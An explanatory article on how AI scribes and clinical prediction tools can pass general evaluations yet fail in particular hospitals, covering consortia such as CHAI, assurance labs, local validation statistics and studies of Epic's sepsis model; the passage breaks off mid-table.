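# Can sector consortia and assurance labs catch AI failures that general model evaluations miss?

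## What general evaluations, assurance labs, consortia and registries do

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build general-purpose AI models and test each one before release. A hospital, bank or law firm usually buys an application, which combines one or more models with data sources, instructions, an interface and safeguards. The organisation that uses the application is the deployer. In a general model evaluation, the developer or an outside evaluator tests the model itself, without reference to a particular place of use. Context-specific testing examines an AI system on the tasks, data, users or workflow of a particular use. Several kinds of institution now carry out context-specific testing, set standards for it or publish its results. These institutions are most developed in healthcare.

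Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI scribe, software that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the visit note for the doctor to correct and sign. The vendor built the scribe on a general model, adding speech recognition, note templates and a link to the hospital's records. Testers can examine the model, the scribe, or the scribe as this hospital's doctors use it.

### The model

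The developer tests a model first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in more than 200 pages, includes results on two medical benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, which has 5,000 patient conversations and more than 48,000 marking criteria written by experts. It scored 74.2% on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations written by physicians, covering consultations, research and documentation. Another Claude model marked the answers, and the model under test had no tools or customised instructions.

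The documentation tasks in these benchmarks come closest to the work of the scribe the hospital is buying, but they match it only loosely because they supply text, while the scribe starts from a spoken conversation between two people in a room. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also brought in outside evaluators, but it uses their findings to judge systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that frontier laws address, and to decide whether to launch a model. The results are public.

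OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is public too. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on the model without the safeguards added in products, to see its underlying behaviour. This is a sensible way to study a model, but the results describe a version of the model that no hospital will buy. General evaluations can also be set up incorrectly. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

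### The application

*Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives context and complexity as two reasons why testing a finished product differs from testing the model. It was published by AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit whose pilot paired outside testers with working applications. The standard a product must meet depends on its context, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented statements than a company's internal helpdesk can. Products are also more complex because they connect the model to other data, processes and systems, which can cause further failures. For example, if speech recognition software mishears a drug name, the wrong drug may end up in the clinical note even if the model does well on tests of medical knowledge.

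Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration, the American public health system for former soldiers, tested AI scribes at this level. They gave audio recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reports that speakers had accents in two of the recordings, masks muffled both voices in another, and one had background noise. A text benchmark contains none of these difficulties. The researchers did not disclose the vendors, so the study can inform a hospital about scribes as a class but not about which of the 11 to avoid.

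Vendors also test their own products, and they dispute how scribes should be evaluated. The raters in the Veterans study used a modified form of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on the overall quality of a clinical document. In a white paper covered in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*, the scribe company Suki contends that such frameworks may miss the errors that matter most, such as invented medication doses and missing diagnoses. Suki has an obvious interest in how buyers score scribes, but its concern is reasonable, and figures from a hospital that doesn't sell a scribe support it.

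### The application in one hospital

That hospital system is UC Davis Health in California, which ran a two-month pilot in July and August 2024 before any wide rollout. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and content that was real but misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk if uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

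The pilot team also gave each draft an overall score from 0 to 4, allotting one point to each of four kinds of error and deducting for severity. The median score was 4.0. Under this formula, a draft with a single error of the worst grade loses one point and still scores 3. Only 11 of the 356 drafts scored below 3, fewer than the 19 with a serious error. An average of this type can therefore look excellent even when some notes are dangerous, which is roughly Suki's complaint.

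If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained a serious error. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers, most rated fewer drafts than the team had asked for, and each judged notes of their own visits from memory rather than against a transcript, so they could miss an omission if they had forgotten the same detail. The survey of drafts also does not show how many serious errors remained in signed notes. The vendor's editing data, available for 960 notes, suggest that some could have, because physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. The product's safety depends partly on how doctors edit the drafts, which a test cannot measure if it leaves out the hospital's doctors.

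The hospital gets the results at this level first, and outsiders see them only if the hospital publishes them. In this case, the pilot ended in August 2024 and the hospital published the results in 2026.

### Consortia, labs, model cards and registries

A sector consortium is a group of developers, deployers and others in one industry that agrees on standards or shares testing. The main American example in healthcare is the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. CHAI typically produces documents, such as its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for scribes, which lists several dozen measures and assigns each to the developer, the deployer or both, before or after deployment. For example, both should check how many of the medical terms in a visit the scribe captures, while only the deployer should check that every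 patient received notice of the recording. Some measures, such as the effect on doctors' burnout, make sense only as post-deployment monitoring, which is the repeated measurement of a system's performance and effects once it is in use.

CHAI presents its thresholds as reference points and tells organisations to adjust them to a local baseline. They do need adjusting. One measure calls for remedial work when the speech recognition's word error rate differs by more than 0.10 between groups of speakers, while a closely related measure sets the threshold at 0.15. Both cover accent and dialect, so a scribe with a gap of 0.12 between two accents would fail one and pass the other. A framework like this lists what a hospital should look for, but someone still has to run the test.

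An assurance lab is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests AI systems and reports the results to buyers, users or the public. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* proposed a network of these labs because the United States had no public, nationwide mechanism for evaluating health AI objectively in clinical settings. CHAI took up the idea. Under the plan described in its *Building Trust in Health AI*, labs would measure accuracy and bias, compare performance across patient groups, simulate deployment, study usability with health professionals and continue monitoring afterwards. The results would be public. The labs would complement local validation, which measures a model's performance on data from the institution that will use it. Small and rural hospitals that lack the staff for local validation stood to gain the most. Fierce Healthcare reports that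 the national network is no longer planned.

Individual labs do exist. UMass Chan Medical School's *The AI Assurance Lab @ UMass Chan* describes one with simulation rooms and a partnership with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. But labs with this name can do different work. The "AI Assurance Lab" that NIH, the American medical research agency, is considering would mainly supply researchers with playbooks, benchmarks and testing methods, and would not independently evaluate products such as AI scribes for hospitals (NIH, 2026).

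A model card is a standard summary of an AI system's intended use, data, performance and limits, usually written by its developer. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* covers one product in one health use. CHAI distinguishes that product from the system around it, which includes the technical infrastructure and the staff in the workflow. Developers fill in the card through an online form. A registry is a searchable collection of model cards or records about AI products, and CHAI's is open to anyone. With a card, the hospital in the example could send the vendor fewer emails, but the card would report only tests that somebody had already run.

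### Testing, certification and accreditation

The certificates that vendors and hospitals display are easily mistaken for test results. According to ISO, the international standards organisation, testing determines one or more characteristics of an object or product, while certification is an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* explains that ISO uses "accreditation" to mean a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. CHAI's plan to "certify" labs against the laboratory standard ISO 17025 would have been accreditation in this sense.

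In American healthcare, by contrast, accreditation usually means that an outside body has approved an organisation's processes. URAC, which has accredited healthcare organisations for 35 years, now offers AI accreditation to hospitals and developers, but its *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI* states that this does not certify the safety or effectiveness of any AI system. The Joint Commission, best known for accrediting hospitals, offers a certification for responsible use of AI that covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that it "does not validate or certify individual products or tools". Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.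 The Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, has a technical standard for predictive health AI, but developers declare their own compliance and the standard does not cover AI scribes, according to Fierce Healthcare.

So the hospital could hold the Joint Commission's certificate and buy its scribe from a URAC-accredited vendor even if no outside party had ever compared a recording with a note. Process requirements may still lead to testing. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance behind the certificate, tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample representative of where it will be used. It also argues that hospitals should monitor AI tools themselves because the tools "may not undergo consistent external review". If a failure turns up this way, the hospital has found it, at the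 certifier's prompting.

### Measures of accuracy

A prediction tool gives each patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Like much health AI, it doesn't generate text. Suppose such a tool monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 100 of them develop it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 180 | 260 |
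| No alert | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition, here sepsis, who trigger an alert. For this tool it is 80/100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who don't trigger one, which is 720/900, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is 80/260, or about 31%.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same model is used at a hospital where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 80%, it gives 16 correct alerts and 196 false ones. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7.5%.

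These figures all apply to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the area beneath the line formed by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The table allows 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 would mean the tool ranks the equivalent of 76,500 correctly. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

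AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether the predicted risks match how often the condition occurs, so about 30% of patients assigned a 30% risk should have it. If the tool had assigned each of the 260 patients with alerts a 60% risk, it would have predicted 156 cases among them, nearly double the 80 that occurred. Halving every score would halve that prediction without changing the AUC. Researchers can calculate all five measures on a hospital's own patients (local validation) or on data from places or periods that the developer did not use to build the model (external validation).

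Only part of this applies to scribes. CHAI's "medical term recall" is a measure of sensitivity, the share of relevant terms from a visit that appear in the note. An invented diagnosis is a kind of false positive. But specificity has no clear meaning for free text, because nobody can count everything a note correctly leaves out. Evaluators instead use error rates and severity ratings like those at UC Davis.

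### What counts as a catch

A catch is a failure found by context-specific testing that the developer's available evaluations had not shown. Four questions decide whether a case is one, and how much it says for consortia and labs:

- Was the failure absent from the developer's available evaluations? Developers may know more than they publish, so absence from the public record does not prove ignorance.
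- Who found it: a consortium, a lab, academics, an auditor or users?
- Did they find it before or after deployment?
- Did anyone act on it, for instance by fixing the product, declining to buy it or changing how staff use it?

In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor compared the scribe's drafts with physicians' judgement, not with the vendor's own test results, so the vendor may already have known that its scribe invents things. UC Davis's own doctors found the errors before the wide rollout but during visits with real patients, so the pilot only partly counts as catching them before deployment. UC Davis then moved towards broader use and prioritised long-term monitoring, which responds to the errors but does not fix the scribe.

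UC Davis and the Veterans researchers were not acting as consortia or assurance labs, and neither are academics who pick a product, test it on hospital data and publish what they find. Their studies are good evidence of what context-specific testing can find, but they don't show that consortia or labs find it in practice, because those bodies may lack the access, money or mandate to run the same test. Credit will sometimes be shared, for example when a hospital discovers a fault by applying measures that CHAI, a consortium, supplied.

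## Theoretical reasons a model can pass general tests and fail in one place

A model's test score carries over to a hospital only as far as the hospital's patients, equipment, records and staff resemble those the test data came from. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which the data can change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not, as when a clinic starts seeing older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same as before, as with flu in winter. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, for instance because doctors start treating a disease in a new way. The paper is about changes over time, but a move from one hospital to another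 can involve all three at once.

Most of the worked-out theory concerns tools that detect or predict a condition, not scribes.

### Different patients or customers

An alert is less likely to be correct where the condition is rarer, as in the earlier sepsis example. Suppose two hospitals each use a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on 1,000 people. The condition affects 20% of the people at the first hospital, a specialist centre, and 2% at the second, a general hospital.

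| | Specialist centre | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 14% |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In both places, an alert multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by eight (80% divided by 10%). But the odds start at 1 to 4 in the specialist centre and 1 to 49 in the general hospital, so an alert raises them to 2 to 1 and 8 to 49 respectively. A developer could accurately publish the sensitivity and specificity measured at the specialist centre, and staff at the general hospital would still get about six false alerts for every correct one. A bank would have the same problem if it bought a fraud detector from a vendor whose other customers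 experience more fraud.

This calculation assumes pure label shift, in which prevalence changes but sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In practice, they often change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that tests mostly misclassify people close to the diagnostic cut-off, and the proportion of such people varies between settings. In their hypothetical example, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare clear cases from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. For a family doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first set of figures, but 50% based on the second.

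In one of their simulations, specificity rose and sensitivity fell as prevalence decreased. If the general hospital followed this pattern, it would get fewer false alerts than the table shows but miss more than a fifth of its cases.

Calibration can vary between groups of patients even more than ranking does. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting hospital deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval for AUC, which measures ranking, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model could have seen anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

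### Different equipment and records

A model can also learn from how a hospital handles its patients rather than from signs of disease. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order. The model seems to have relied heavily on clues about who gets an urgent scan on which machine. The developers had split their images at random into training and test sets, so the same clues worked in both. Those clues would help little in a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody.

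In other cases the equipment removes information that the model needs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) ran a public lung-nodule detector on 21 CT scans and then simulated poorer scanning conditions. The detector found 57 of 126 nodules in the original scans, 52 or 53 with the added noise of a simulated lower radiation dose, and 33 with simulated slices 5 mm thick. The study was small and the detector performed poorly from the start, but a tester who had tried only noisy images would have concluded that the model was robust.

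Medical records vary depending on who writes them. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, also described by Van Calster and colleagues, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians. A follow-up survey showed that clinicians with high rates had asked about it more thoroughly. A model trained on these records would treat differences in how thoroughly clinicians asked as differences between patients.

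### A threshold set elsewhere

A model can rank patients well but have the wrong threshold for flagging them. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on records of 115,973 women at five British screening services. It detected more cancers than the first human reader, and its performance held up across all five services. They then ran it in the background at 12 London sites, with a threshold based on the older data. At the two services running those sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further investigation, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

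The AUC, which ignores thresholds, was 0.98 in both the old records and the live data, so it could not have revealed the problem. The failure was serious, since recalls make women anxious and take up clinics' time, but two weeks of local data were enough to find it and partly correct it. Sepsis tools have the same weakness. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cut-off needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

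A model's predictions can become less accurate over time, just as they can when it is used in a new place. EuroSCORE, a model of deaths after heart surgery, predicted 5.6% mortality in Britain and Ireland at the start of a study covering 2001 to 2011, when actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and actual mortality was 2.8%. Van Calster and colleagues report no systematic decline in its AUC.

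### A training target that stands in badly for the goal

Developers train models on what the records contain, which may not be what the buyer cares about. Suppose a health system wants to find its sickest patients and buys a model that predicts healthcare costs. If two patients are equally ill but one struggles to get appointments, that patient costs less and gets a lower score. The model can pass every test of how well it predicts costs and still direct help to the wrong people. Researchers found this fault in a widely used care-management algorithm. The harm depends on how unequal access to care is in a given place.

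Local testing does not solve this unless someone measures illness by something other than cost. A hospital that checks the model against its own cost data will confirm that the model works.

Targets that sound purely medical can be unreliable too. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that one model's measured performance varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. A scribe vendor would have a similar problem if it tuned its product to earn high overall ratings from doctors, because those ratings can fail to reflect a wrong dose.

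### Faults in the data and software around the model

A model can receive the wrong input or none at all. If a hospital's software sends blood glucose in millimoles per litre to a model that expects milligrams per decilitre, a high reading of 180 arrives as 10, which would be dangerously low. The model is working correctly, so tests on clean data would not show the fault. Missing data can be just as damaging. At one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour without the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score.

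Accuracy studies tend to leave out images that the AI fails to process. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, began with 28,016 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. They excluded 4,256 from one site because its device was incompatible with the AI until September 2023, and another 485 that the AI could not process for other reasons, together about 17% of the set. The exclusions were reasonable because these images had no scores to assess, but the published sensitivity describes only the remaining images. A clinic would want to know about the excluded images before it reduced its human reading.

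The model's results also have to be recorded. Kelly and colleagues note that, at the time of the London trial, Britain's national breast screening software could not record AI results automatically.

### The behaviour of users

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. If a tool with 80% sensitivity runs in a ward where nurses follow up 90% of correct alerts, it leads to action in 72% of cases. If they follow up only half, it leads to action in 40%. Two wards could differ this much even with identical patients, equipment and software. Low prevalence makes follow-up less likely, because it raises the proportion of false alerts, and staff who see six false alerts for each correct one have good reason to start ignoring them.

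Users of a medical chatbot may leave out an important symptom or misread the answer, and a benchmark made of complete written cases can't measure either error.

Users can also make a good model look bad. If doctors respond to an alert and prevent the predicted event, the record shows an alert with no event, which looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on these records could learn to rate such patients as low risk.

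### Why a lab can miss a local failure

Suppose an assurance lab tests a tool at ten hospitals with the same number of sick patients at each. Sensitivity is 90% at nine hospitals and 50% at the tenth, so the pooled sensitivity is (9 × 90% + 50%) / 10 = 86%. A buyer who required at least 85% would accept the tool, even though it missed half the sick patients at the tenth hospital.

This happened on a smaller scale in the Swiss mammography data. With a single threshold of 23 out of 100, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.8% overall. It reached 90.5% on both the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine, where the AI gave much lower scores. The vendor had told Blum and colleagues that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Giving the Philips machine its own threshold of 16 raised sensitivity there to 77.1%, still the lowest of the three.

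A lab can avoid hiding such a gap by publishing results for each site and machine, but each result will then be based on fewer cases. Only 35 of the women scanned on the Philips machine had cancer, so the 95% confidence interval around 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%.

Publishing separate results for each test site doesn't help a hospital that resembles none of them. If one hospital in ten has a serious problem with a tool, a lab that picks five hospitals at random has a 59% chance (0.9 to the power of 5) of missing all the affected ones. With ten hospitals the chance is 35%, and the lab would need 29 to get it below 5%. Real labs are also unlikely to pick at random, because they depend on partners with usable data. A lab that traces a failure to its cause can still warn places it never tested, for example by advising any clinic with a Philips machine to check its threshold.

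### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a test finds no failures in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Excluding a rate above 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 cases with no failures.

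Most local pilots are far smaller. In a UC Davis pilot with 7,545 notes, physicians rated 356 scribe drafts. If they never saw a particular type of error, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.84%, so the pilot's notes could have contained as many as 64 such errors.

Even 3,000 cases is an optimistic estimate. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug trials, so a lab needs about 30,000 patients in total to get the same assurance for a group that makes up a tenth of them. Notes from the same few doctors are not independent, so 3,000 of them provide less evidence than 3,000 independent cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a report that they found none. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, they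 need 6,000 cases.

Estimating sensitivity takes many patients too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome group. At 2% prevalence, a study would need 5,000 to 10,000 patients to reach that number.

Large failures are much easier to find. If a tool has a 90% chance of catching each case, it will catch 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it will catch 15 or more only about 2% of the time. So the tenth hospital in the pooling example could probably have found its problem with 20 confirmed cases.

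### Shared labs or local validation

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published online in JAMA in December 2023, argued for testing AI in shared labs. Nigam Shah and colleagues wrote that guidance on evaluating AI already existed but nobody was applying it consistently. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024), they also criticized studies of AI models for using different criteria, which makes the models hard to compare, and suggested that labs could help developers fix any faults that testing found.

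The economic argument is stronger still. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) ask why thousands of healthcare organisations should each do the same work. A hospital can rely on a state licence instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency licenses AI. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Among hospitals using AI, 61% had checked its accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked it for bias.

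Two months before the JAMA article, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in Nature Medicine that a model's results elsewhere are a poor guide to how it will perform locally (*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*). Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and the usual statistics don't show whether a tool improves care. Many models also use "operational inputs", data about how a hospital delivers care, which need not mean the same thing at every hospital. Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

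They propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records and then run it in "silent mode", where staff compare its predictions with what happens. The hospital then tunes the model on this data, starts using the model and repeats the checks regularly. Under their proposal, a hospital has to do this even if a similar one already has. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, points out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two patient populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and workflows.

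The two proposals are less opposed than they look. Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both, and the JAMA article gave the need for local testing as one reason to build a network instead of a single national lab. John Halamka, who also co-wrote the JAMA article, warned with Cerrato in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (2024) that a network that ignored local workflows would probably approve algorithms that fall short.

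Local validation is clearly better at catching faults that exist only on site, such as a bad data feed or a threshold that doesn't suit the hospital's patients. A shared lab working on pooled data cannot detect them. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the first testing service CHAI certified could not offer local validation.

Youssef and colleagues overstate what local validation can do when they write that it can robustly assess fairness. A small hospital with 40 confirmed cases may have only four from a given minority group, too few to give a reliable error rate. A silent trial also can't show how staff will behave, because nobody acts on the predictions. Local analysts can also choose a flattering measure without meaning to. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas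 and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.86 from their hospital data when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. A lab could at least make everybody calculate the figure in the same way.

"Replaced" is also too strong for a product sold to many hospitals. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was built, but accepts that researchers must repeat it as populations and care change. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, basing the type of validation on how widely the developer intends to deploy the tool.

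Labs can anticipate some local conditions by simulating them. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an AI agent that alters test images to imitate different lighting, cameras and scanners. Modest changes in brightness cut a melanoma detector's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The audit also predicted that the detector would do worse on off-centre, unevenly lit photographs, and its AUC fell by more than 15% on a separate dataset of such images. Each audit cost less than half a dollar. These results favour central testing for differences that someone can anticipate, but such testing would not expose one hospital's mislabelled glucose readings.

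The arithmetic therefore supports splitting the work. Only a lab, or hospitals pooling their data, can gather the thousands of cases needed to rule out rare failures or measure performance in small groups. A single hospital can check for large failures in its own setting, often with only 20 to 100 confirmed cases. This arrangement is weakest at small hospitals that lack the staff for even that check.

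### When a second test adds protection

Suppose that out of 100 failures, a general evaluation misses 30 and a sector test misses 40. If the two tests' misses are independent, the sector test also misses 40% of the 30, so 12 failures get past both. But the sector test could miss all 30 if both tests miss the same kinds of failure, or catch all 30 if it is strong where the general evaluation is weak.

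A sector test's value to a buyer depends on how many of the first test's misses it catches. The buyer can learn little about this from the sector test's overall detection rate, which is 60% in each scenario. A lab that tests a scribe on the vendor's own recordings, made in a quiet room, will tend to miss what the vendor missed. If a developer and a lab both test a care-management model against costs, neither will notice that it misses patients with poor access to care. Using new recordings, a different target or real users makes the sector test more valuable, even if its overall detection rate is no higher.

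Mammography gives a rough idea of the possible gain, since two readers usually check each image. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with an AI. The human and AI pair found 231 cancers that the two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. Some of the gain comes from the AI being more sensitive than the first human reader, not just from the AI and the human missing different cancers.

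Two tests are unlikely to be fully independent even when they use separate data, because a case that is hard for one tester is often hard for the next. For example, an omission from a clinical note is difficult to spot whoever employs the reviewer. For a typical pair of tests with these miss rates, probably between 12% and 30% of failures escape both.

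## Validation of clinical prediction models on hospital records

Researchers can test a prediction model on hospital records by comparing its scores for past patients with those patients' outcomes. Two such studies became the standard examples of a widely sold model failing a test its developer had not run. One examined a sepsis alarm, and the other examined a tool for deciding who gets extra care.

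### The first Epic Sepsis Model

At the time of the study, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic record software. Epic developed its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged hospitalisations, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

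Much of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies, a difference a hospital could not have learned from the AUC alone. Singh thought Epic had chosen a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients, not that it had made an error in its analysis.

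Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, calling the researchers' set-up "hypothetical" and saying they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. This defence is weak, because Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6 for its own alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

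Epic's stronger argument was that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time. Some of them might have done better if staff had acted on the alerts, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find each of these patients.

The researchers worked at a hospital that used the product, and they published after hundreds of other hospitals had adopted it. No consortium or assurance lab was involved.

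### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A second Michigan team, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), examined whether the model gave doctors any new information. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they calculated the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalisations three times, each time counting only the scores up to a different cutoff time.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
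|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before that point, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

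The likely reason is that antibiotics were among the model's inputs. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them would raise the score, so the model would appear to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

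This explains only part of the drop, because early predictions are also based on less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Over the same step, the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. On this rough comparison, more than half of the drop for Epic's model could reflect the difficulty of predicting sepsis early.

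### Other hospitals and other Epic tools

The first sepsis model performed worse at some hospitals than at others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. At the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs, 12% of patients had sepsis, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers who studied the network suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. If so, the variation comes from differences in patients rather than a fault in any hospital's data or software.

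Patel and colleagues also pooled outside validations of Epic's other tools and compared them with the company's figures.

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
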